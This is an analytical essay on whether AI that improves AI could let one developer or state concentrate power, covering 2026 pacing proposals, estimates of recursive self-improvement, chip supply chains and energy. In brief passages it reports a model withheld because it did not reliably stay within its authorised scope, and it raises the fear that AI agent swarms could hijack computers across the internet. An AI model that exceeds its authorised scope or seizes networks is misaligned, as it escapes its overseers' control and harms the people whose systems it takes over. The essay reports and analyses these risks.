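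MacAskill and Moorhouse instead want data centres and the essential parts of the semiconductor supply chain spread across democratic countries, so that no single government could seize everything by sending soldiers to the buildings on its own territory. They also want many parties, both within and between countries, to keep access to frontier AI.

The effect would depend on how countries divided the supply chain. If each had a different stage of production, they would all need one another, and any of them could obstruct a would-be ruler, or obstruct everyone else for selfish reasons. If each had a complete supply chain, none could cut off the others, but a safety limit would be harder to enforce because a country that rejected it could carry on alone. More data centres would also give thieves more places to attack. Since the proposal covers only democracies, it would not stop them from acting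 together to shut out the rest of the world.

Several projects could instead work under common limits, with outside checks on each. This would keep some of the rivalry that protects against a single ruler, while making it less of a disadvantage for a company to be careful. The main proposals of 2026 are of this kind.

### What companies and governments agreed in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face incident also worried him. He feared that in six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought that even an extra year or two of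 safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

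OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit evaluators as well. Elon Musk supported pacing too, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he expected research to continue at the same speed, with companies perhaps keeping new capabilities from the public. That arrangement would protect poorly against concentrated power, because the companies could still use their better systems to improve AI further, while everyone else fell behind without knowing by how much.

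In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition encourages recklessness, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down could protect their lead as well as the public.

The same suspicion arises between countries. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, Amodei insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported restricting sales of advanced chips to China. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter commentary by Alberto, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times calling the plan an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. US President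 Donald Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and has an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also hires an independent auditor and sets up an independent board committee, which receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

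The accord creates no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing. None of its four layers limits how fast a company may advance or how much power it may gain by doing so. The accord might still help expose misuse of AI inside a company, if the auditors had enough access and could report their findings to someone outside the company.

The American and Chinese governments have agreed on less. After Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, and Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. The channel can keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it relies on each side to report truthfully, and it doesn't let either side inspect the other's data centres. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, argues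 that coordination on AI is structurally harder than nuclear arms control was.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei reported that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He also outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing of the frontier, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI. He still opposed a complete pause because he considered it infeasible and did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same, and that even the standards it hopes they will copy are "woefully inadequate".

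A speed limit on AI research inside companies would do more to prevent a runaway lead than delaying product releases would. In the small model of lead and diffusion, it would lower b, the rate at which an existing lead helps the leader move faster, giving rivals more time to catch up. But somebody would have to measure the speed and grant exceptions, probably including some for the government's own projects. If one office made those decisions alone, it could exempt its favourite developer and hold all the others to the limit.

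## Does AI that improves AI give one developer a lasting lead?

The argument that one developer could gain a runaway lead assumes that AI systems can improve AI software faster and faster, and that one developer would gain more from this than its rivals. If either assumption is false, a speed limit on AI research would do little to prevent such a lead. Current estimates put the feedback loop in software close to the point where it would sustain itself, with wide uncertainty in both directions. The evidence on who would gain most is weaker because it comes mostly from rankings of released models, while companies do their research with unreleased systems.

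### When each improvement pays for the next

Economists often summarise the software loop with a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Software efficiency means how much AI work a given set of chips can do. If r is 2, a laboratory that doubles its total research doubles its efficiency twice, so the same chips do four times as much work.

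Suppose that AI systems do all the research, that the number of chips is fixed, and that the research done each month is proportional to software efficiency. To double its efficiency, the laboratory has to multiply its total research so far by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. But each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the work gets done twice as fast. Each doubling then takes

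2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. Progress therefore speeds up if r is above one and slows down if r is below one, the same threshold that 80,000 Hours gives for the software loop. (The formula assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. If they partly duplicate one another's efforts, the ratio moves closer to one but stays on the same side of it.)

Nobody has observed a laboratory where AI does all the research, so every estimate of r comes from research that people did. Eth and Davidson (2025) used such evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* to argue that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. That same year, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used computer vision data to get a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

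The best data come from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers record how much each change improves it. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* compares those improvements with the number of tests the developers ran, and estimates r at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The paper also estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. All four median estimates are above one, but each is based on a single measured growth rate and none is statistically distinguishable from one. For the American economy as a whole, r is only about 0.3, so software research seems to have unusually high returns.

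The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The table shows what some of these values would mean if the first doubling took six months.

| r | Where the value comes from | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for five doublings (a 32-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Davidson and Houlden, low end | 2.83 | About 49 years |
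| 0.83 | Epoch AI, computer chess | 1.15 | About 41 months |
| 1.07 | Tadepalli, central value | 0.96 | About 27 months |
| 1.2 | Davidson and Houlden, central value | 0.89 | About 24 months |
| 3.6 | Davidson and Houlden, high end | 0.61 | About 14 months |

At a steady pace, five doublings would take 30 months. The central estimates are a few months shorter, a much less dramatic change than the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests. But their ranges are wide. At one end, the loop practically stops after two doublings, and at the other, it completes all five in little more than a year.

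Most of this spread comes from disagreement about how fast software has been improving. Tadepalli calculates r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. By his figures, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which puts r just above one. But the efficiency figure combines four very different estimates. Using only the one he considers most relevant, which is based on the falling price of running models at a fixed level of performance, gives an r of about 1.4.

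The lowest of the four, which would give about 0.1, comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old AI designs with and without later innovations. Nearly all the improvement they could account for between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that pay off more as training runs get larger. Improvement that did not depend on scale was about 9% a year. If that is the right measure for a laboratory whose supply of chips has stopped growing, AI's improvements to its own software would do little to speed up further improvements.

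Tadepalli's main argument is that r alone does not settle the question. The standard model treats a large number of weak researchers as a substitute for a good one. Taken literally, it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore adds a second condition, that the share of research tasks AI can do at all must also grow fast enough. Otherwise, the tasks left to humans will hold back overall progress.

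To estimate this, he uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, on the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. On his assumptions, each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the research work that still needs humans. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the required 1. Efficiency is the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of his simulations, and both hold in 49%. That 49% is the share of simulations in which the loop sustains itself when the inputs vary across the published evidence, which is poor, and he warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. In his model, AI also never takes over the last human tasks, and better-than-human judgement about what to research counts only as a gain in efficiency.

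### Do more researchers need more chips?

Much of AI research consists of training models to see what happens, which is missing from the reasoning so far because it treats research as thinking. A laboratory that suddenly had ten times as many AI researchers would still have the same chips for experiments. By one estimate, final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments and similar work used the other 90%.

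The dispute is about the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which measures how easily a laboratory can replace one with the other. If it is high, clever researchers can make do with fewer or smaller experiments, but if it is near zero, they can achieve little without the compute to run them. Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first empirical estimate for frontier AI in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, and their two models gave opposite results. In their baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so the loop of AI improving AI could accelerate without more chips. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity is about zero and extra researchers may achieve little. Their data on compute and wages were limited, so the choice between the models depends largely on how much one thinks frontier-sized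 experiments matter.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives an intermediate case. It attributes about two-thirds of research output to compute and one-third to labour, which reduces the return to extra researchers roughly threefold and puts it below one. Suppose a 1% increase in AI labour raises research output by a%, with compute fixed. Twice as many AI researchers then work only 2^a times as fast, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. With r = 1.2, that factor rises from 0.89 at a = 1 to 1.41 at a = 1/3, so progress slows down instead of gently speeding up. At a = 1/3, progress would accelerate only if r were above 3.

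The effects of research labour and hardware on algorithmic progress are hard to separate in the historical record, because both inputs grew together. The forum post *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* gives rough estimates that algorithms have been improving three- to fourfold a year, while research labour grew about 1.6-fold (after a deduction for duplicated effort) and hardware fourfold. If labour caused all the improvement, each doubling of labour produced more than two doublings of efficiency, and the case for an explosion is good. But adding more AI researchers would achieve almost nothing if hardware caused all of it.

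Better software also reduces the compute needed for an experiment of constant size, so a fixed stock of chips can run more such experiments each year. This may not help if the experiments that matter are always those at the scale of the newest models, and Epoch AI considers it possible that software progress does little to reduce the compute they need. Tadepalli leaves experiments out of his model, so his results cannot rule out this objection and are probably too favourable to an explosion if it is right.

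The finding that most improvements help only at scale also suggests that a shortage of compute can limit the gains from better algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with a deliberately extreme case, in which a model's capability equals its training compute multiplied by either the quality of its algorithms or its training compute, whichever is smaller. A laboratory with 10 units of compute and algorithms of quality 5 has a capability of 50. Raising the algorithms' quality to 10 doubles capability to 100, but raising it to 20 or 200 adds nothing more until the laboratory gets more chips. Under these conditions, automated research would produce rapid progress until hardware ran short, and the developer with the most chips would advance furthest.

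### How much of the research AI does now

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's staff wrote code by hand until 2023, copied short snippets from chatbots for the next two years, and then began to use agents that write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite two of its figures. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models.

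In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research Claude leads. It sorted its model research and development into 378 categories of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Claude's share of the work it led, under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. However, Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and Tadepalli could not use the data because the company published only totals, not the list of tasks or their individual ratings.

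Automating a large share of the work doesn't necessarily make it much faster. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the speed of its progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the new constraint inside the company, which may partly explain this. Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project finishes only twice as fast, and further improvements in writing code can't make it any faster.

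Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They also assume that each past doubling of efficiency took about one doubling of research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research output, or roughly 15% more research for every point.

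The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was not clear that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high. METR's own survey of technical workers found a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2–4% per point.

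Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself. That is reasonable for the period as a whole but less so for the present, because an average over 16 points hides any recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, which exceeds the threshold. The researchers say the effect is probably growing, and two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

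AI agents working alone have produced less impressive results in tests. METR gave six AI models a task from a public contest in which people try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each further 1% took about 16 hours of work. The AI models started from one of the best entries and could each spend up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports.

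Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps with the harvest but can reach only the low branches. It may clear them very quickly, but then progress depends again on whoever can reach higher. A new model with a longer reach would start another burst. Progress would seem to accelerate for a while after each release, so a few months of this would be poor evidence that the loop had become self-sustaining.

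The burst could also be confined to research whose results are easy to check. A program's speed is easy to measure, for example, so AI can test thousands of variations overnight. But some of these improvements are limited, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could accelerate progress in programming and mathematics before messier fields, in which case a developer might pull ahead in software without gaining a comparable advantage in business, politics or war.

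### Whether the leader gains more than the rest

Suppose the loop becomes self-sustaining. Two laboratories have the same number of chips and learn nothing from each other, but the leader's software is twice as efficient. The follower will take six months to next double its software's efficiency. The formula for r then gives the gap two years later.

At r = 0.4, the leader's advantage shrinks from 2-fold to about 1.1-fold, because its next ideas are much harder to find than the follower's. At Tadepalli's r = 1.07, the advantage grows only to 2.3-fold, and at r = 1.2 to about 3.6-fold. At r = 3.6, the leader's calculated efficiency becomes infinite after about nine months, well before the two years are over. In reality, the leader would reach some physical limit before then, and the follower would reach the same limit about six months later. A very strong loop would therefore give the leader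 an enormous advantage for half a year, and whether that advantage becomes permanent depends on what the leader does in that time.

Acceleration alone therefore clearly favours the leader only if r is well above one, and the central estimates are not that high. Cunningham and colleagues are more worried. They write that relatively small differences in technical skill between developers could lead to large gaps in capability and power. That would follow if r were high, or if the leader also used its software to produce more chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes this feedback loop from the one in software.

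Both laboratories in this example keep all their discoveries secret, which real ones have never managed. So far, developers have often overtaken one another. From February 2024 to June 2026, first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by about four months. On a separate index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in early September 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead by the end of the month.

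This is good evidence that being first has not, by itself, been enough to stay ahead. It also fits Hanson's view that progress consists of many small insights. In the training contest, 82 steps together made training 33 times faster, an average of about 4% per step, so a competitor who missed one step lost little.

But most of these 28 months passed before AI did much of the research. When Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research, a better Claude could not have done much to extend Anthropic's lead. The figures show how strong copying and competition were when AI contributed little to improving AI, but they don't establish what happens when it contributes a lot.

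A rough estimate of the leader's current advantage can start from Epoch AI's finding that the best score on its index has been rising by about 14 points a year, or a little over one point a month. If each point makes researchers 9% more productive, a developer one month ahead does research about 10% faster than its rival, and one four months ahead about 50% faster. The 10% figure is close to the 0.10 that the earlier model of lead and diffusion assumed for the strength of the loops. It is probably too high, partly because it relies on the staff's estimate of a fourfold gain and partly because progress speeds up less than research does when chips are scarce.

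The estimate is also too high if the leader sells its best model, because a rival's engineers can then use it to write their own code. The leader keeps an advantage only in what it knows and how many copies it can run. The calculation therefore depends on how long only the leader can use its best model.

### What companies keep to themselves

A public ranking records when companies release their models, but their researchers may have been using them for weeks by then. A chart that OpenAI published in September 2026 shows its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and about $600 by late August. The increase became steep in late July. The best guess of Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, was that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

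If he is right, OpenAI's researchers had Astra for about five weeks before its release began on 3 September, not much less than the median stay at the top of Epoch's index. A system may therefore be missing from the rankings for part of the time it is the best model in the world. But spending is a poor measure of results, because the researchers might have been paying more for each answer or letting agents run on problems they would previously have left alone.

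Using a new model privately before release gives a developer a lead only if it does so for longer than its rivals. If every laboratory holds its new models back for five weeks, public rankings show the true order as it was five weeks earlier. But if the leader waits five months and the others five weeks, the rankings could show a close race when one company is far ahead. Nobody outside the companies knows which case is closer to the truth.

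Restrictions on the strongest systems of 2026 have made public access less equal. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk under its own safety rules. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking capabilities, and the version it sells to the public refuses advanced hacking requests. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of the month, with restricted initial access.

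These limits do little to slow a rival's own AI development, because a rival that can buy the public version of Astra can still use it to write training code. But they leave OpenAI and its chosen testers with a means of attack and defence that others lack. A developer could therefore have close competitors on every public test and still hold a large advantage in breaking into their computers. That advantage would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted to use a short lead to stop those competitors.

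Withholding a model altogether would do more to widen the research gap, and OpenAI has done that too. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company that cannot trust its best model with outsiders may not be able to trust it with its own research either. In September OpenAI also said it would pause tool use by its most capable models, except in work it had exempted, until it had better safeguards. During such a pause, the most advanced laboratory may be working with a weaker system than the best it has built while its rivals catch up.

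### Measurements that would decide the matter

Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the software loop sustains itself, more than all his other inputs combined. The loop never sustains itself in the fifth of his simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it does in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Laboratories could provide evidence of the true rate by reporting how much compute each new model needs to match the previous model's performance, both in training and in use. They would have to report this at several scales to show how much of the gain would remain if they stopped buying chips.

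A laboratory could settle the dispute about compute by randomly assigning comparable teams twice the AI labour, twice the compute for experiments, or both. If the teams with only more AI labour made nearly as much progress as those with both, compute would not be limiting research. Because this experiment would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers to estimate how much more their teams would achieve under each condition. Laboratories could also give a new model to half their teams a few weeks before the others and compare the results. Under Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, the loop of AI improving AI would have become self-sustaining if research output rose by more than 15% for each point on Epoch's index.

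Measuring the leader's advantage mostly requires dates that are not yet available. Each company would have to disclose when its researchers began using a system, how capable it was then, and when anyone outside could use it. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could collect this information in confidence and publish only the gaps between companies. They would need to report the gaps in capability as well as in months, because a three-month lead matters more as progress accelerates. If both gaps stayed roughly level while the share of research led by AI rose from a quarter to a half or more, advances would be spreading to other developers about as fast as the leader made them. If both gaps widened in favor of the company with the most automated research, and did so faster than its larger supply of chips could explain, that would be the first direct evidence that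 a lead in AI helps a company extend that lead.

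## Can one actor control the chips and the energy?

AI that improves AI still depends on whoever supplies its chips and electricity. No company or government controls the whole chip supply chain, which runs through the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Electricity is much easier to get, because thousands of power stations can supply it. But a data centre also needs permission to be built and connected to the grid, and a single state governor can delay that for months.

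### From lithography machine to memory chip

Printing the most advanced circuits requires machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, according to IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). ASML expects its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, and some customers are already asking about later years. It sold 17 EUV machines for €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

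A chipmaker that ASML turned away could not buy EUV machines from anyone else. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine, but the prototype had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic target for that. ASML itself depends on the German company Zeiss, which makes the machines' mirrors.

Chip design is more open because it requires skilled engineers and specialised software but no factory. Most of the software comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. Nvidia is the main designer of AI chips, and Google, Amazon and Huawei design their own. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, Google holds about 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and its own chips, called TPUs, provide around three quarters of that. TPUs therefore make up about 19% of the total, so Nvidia cannot have supplied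 more than about 81%. Better AI might help newcomers design chips too, but they would still need a manufacturer to make them.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most AI processors. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that TSMC took a record 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) puts Samsung second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%. These figures include simple chips for televisions and power supplies, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI processors.

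TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre lines, which make processors for AI servers, were full. According to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, the company spent $40.6 billion on factories, equipment and other long-lived assets in the first nine months of 2026. A competitor with as much money would still need years to build its factories, and it would have to join ASML's queue for lithography machines.

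AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips placed close to the processor so that data reaches it quickly. SK hynix had 50% of this market by revenue in the second quarter, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). (The shares add up to 101%.) The order can change quickly. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that the brokerage Bernstein estimates Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion in sales against $7.6 billion. The estimate is approximate because Bernstein based it on South Korean export statistics.

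Memory looks less like a choke point than lithography because it has three suppliers, but a customer can switch only if another supplier has memory to sell. UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026* reports that SK hynix has promised at least half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028 to 14 large customers. SK hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so one government has authority over more than 80% of the high-bandwidth memory market. In the wider market for working memory, The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) gives the two companies a combined share of 67%, Micron 21% and China's CXMT 9%.

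These suppliers could hurt a customer at very different speeds. If ASML stopped deliveries, existing factories would keep making chips, and the shortage would build up over years. If TSMC refused to supply a customer, new processors would stop arriving within months, but those already installed would keep running. Only the data centre's operator or power supplier could stop an AI system the same day.

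### Who holds the finished chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five answer to the same government, but they compete with one another, and much of their hardware serves other customers. Google, for example, divides its compute between its AI laboratory DeepMind, the rest of the company and outside cloud customers, according to Epoch AI.

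The leading laboratories have much less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each used at the end of 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's xAI, 0.6 million. The estimates are rough. DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, so it may have had more than OpenAI.

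The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). OpenAI's share was therefore less than 12%, and the five laboratories together had about 40%. The rest did other work, such as running recommendation systems and smaller companies' models.

A laboratory can grow faster than the world's chip supply for a while by taking chips from those other uses. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If it kept quadrupling each year while the world's stock doubled, OpenAI's share would rise from 12% to about 23% in the first year, 46% in the second and 93% in the third. To reach that share, it would have to outbid almost every other buyer, including rivals with long-term contracts and governments with their own plans.

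Long before that point, further growth would depend on the whole industry producing chips faster. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a much faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes.

### Export controls

Governments can control parts of this chain without owning them. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Its rules also cover many products that foreign companies make with American technology. The Dutch government has not let ASML ship EUV machines to China. In 2025, the United States also stopped sales of chip-design software to China for several weeks, which showed how quickly it could exert control through even a minor stage of the chain.

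China still buys older chipmaking equipment, and accounted for 23% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. These machines can produce many useful chips, though making the most advanced ones with them is slower and more expensive.

China's chipmakers have grown more slowly than their market. UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026) reports that the country's three largest contract manufacturers have a combined market share of about 8.5%, down from about 9.7% in 2022. SMIC's revenue still rose by 20% in a single quarter. But most of the new demand is for advanced chips, and TSMC received almost 80% of the revenue that the ten largest manufacturers added that quarter.

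The gap is wider in finished data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) puts Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) estimates that Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts (MW) of power. Since that is 18% of Colossus 2's power, Horinger gets about half as much computing from each megawatt, perhaps less. A country with plenty of electricity can partly make up for worse chips by running more of them, as long as its factories can produce enough.

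One site is a poor measure of a whole country, because China could spread its chips over many smaller sites. The comparison also does not separate the effect of export controls from China's late start in advanced chipmaking. Still, it suggests that a coalition of governments can keep a rival years behind in hardware.

Export controls on chips require a coalition, however. The United States can forbid exports from its own territory and threaten companies that use its technology, but it can't make ASML or TSMC serve only American customers without Dutch or Taiwanese cooperation. Those governments have their own interests, and refusing to sell gives the excluded country a strong reason to build a replacement. China can also retaliate, and in 2025 it restricted exports of several rare earths, metals that manufacturers use in magnets and precision equipment. Such controls are effective at denying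 chips to another country, but they don't make the country that imposes them self-sufficient.

### Three loops and who is needed for each

These dependencies would matter less if AI could improve so much through software alone that its owner needed no new chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson and colleagues, describes a software loop and two others through which AI might speed up its own production. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips for existing factories to make. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, along with the mines and machines that supply them.

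They expect AI to take over these kinds of work in the same order. Software research happens on computers, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Much of the knowledge in chip research passes from engineers to apprentices outside AI companies, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Building chip factories also requires advanced robots, and robotics has progressed comparatively slowly.

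The table gives their estimates, which they call very rough. Each probability is the chance that a loop keeps accelerating after AI has taken over the work, if nothing such as regulation or war interferes.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude (a trillionfold) |
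| Chip technology | Months to adapt the factories and many months to print new chips | 65% | About 6 orders of magnitude (a millionfold) |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | About 5 orders of magnitude (a hundred-thousandfold), and 9 more with space-based solar power |

The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots and factories, and better designs add to that. Good ideas, however, become harder to find. For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues rely on a historical pattern in which doubling total research on hardware led to about five doublings in the computing a dollar could buy. They expect a lower return from here on, because AI would at first supply only the thinking and because chips are approaching physical limits.

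The room for growth is even more uncertain than the probabilities. For software, Davidson and colleagues suppose that the first AI system to match top human experts needs about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses to learn. Matching the brain would therefore improve efficiency by five orders of magnitude, and they guess that another seven might be possible. If capability keeps rising with effective compute as it has recently, all 12 would equal about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

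The software loop alone could drive a *software* intelligence explosion. Adding the chip technology loop gives what the paper calls an *AI-technology* explosion, with a 75% chance of accelerating and about 18 orders of magnitude of room to grow. All three loops together make a *full-stack* explosion, with a 90% chance of accelerating and room to grow by about 23 orders of magnitude on Earth, or 32 if solar collectors in space captured the Sun's entire output.

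A software explosion would be the fastest route and would also concentrate power the most. It needs only chips that already exist, so whoever has the most chips and the best algorithms could pull far ahead. It would most likely happen in the United States, and power might end up with one country or even one company. An AI-technology explosion would also need the cooperation of chip companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would also involve miners, builders and energy producers. Davidson and colleagues think this last kind would distribute power most broadly and give a larger part to countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia.

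The strength of the software loop therefore affects who holds power as well as how fast AI improves, and current estimates put the loop close to the point where it would sustain itself. In one scenario in the paper, software improves about a thousandfold within a short time, and then progress slows because further gains need better or more chips. The leader would then have excellent AI but would have to wait a long time for hardware. ASML, TSMC and the memory makers could demand almost anything in return for their cooperation, including a promise to share the technology.

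In a faster scenario, software improves at least a millionfold and shortens the delays in making chips. The paper's conclusion about broadly distributed power is less convincing here, because suppliers have influence only while they are hard to replace. A company that could design its own lithography machine and robot factory would need its suppliers for a few years at most. It could also use its lead to buy them, hack them or persuade its government to seize them.

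Even in the gradual version, power spread among companies is not necessarily spread among governments. China has mines, power stations, builders and chip factories under one political authority. If it could solve lithography, it might not need many foreign partners for a full-stack explosion.

### Energy

Unlike chips, electricity does not depend on a few suppliers. The Decoder reports that the world's AI chips needed just over 10 gigawatts (GW) at the start of 2026. That is about 0.3% of the roughly 3,500 GW the world generates on average. Nobody could cut rivals off from energy by buying up power stations, because the other 99.7% is spread across every country and a rival would need only a tiny fraction of it.

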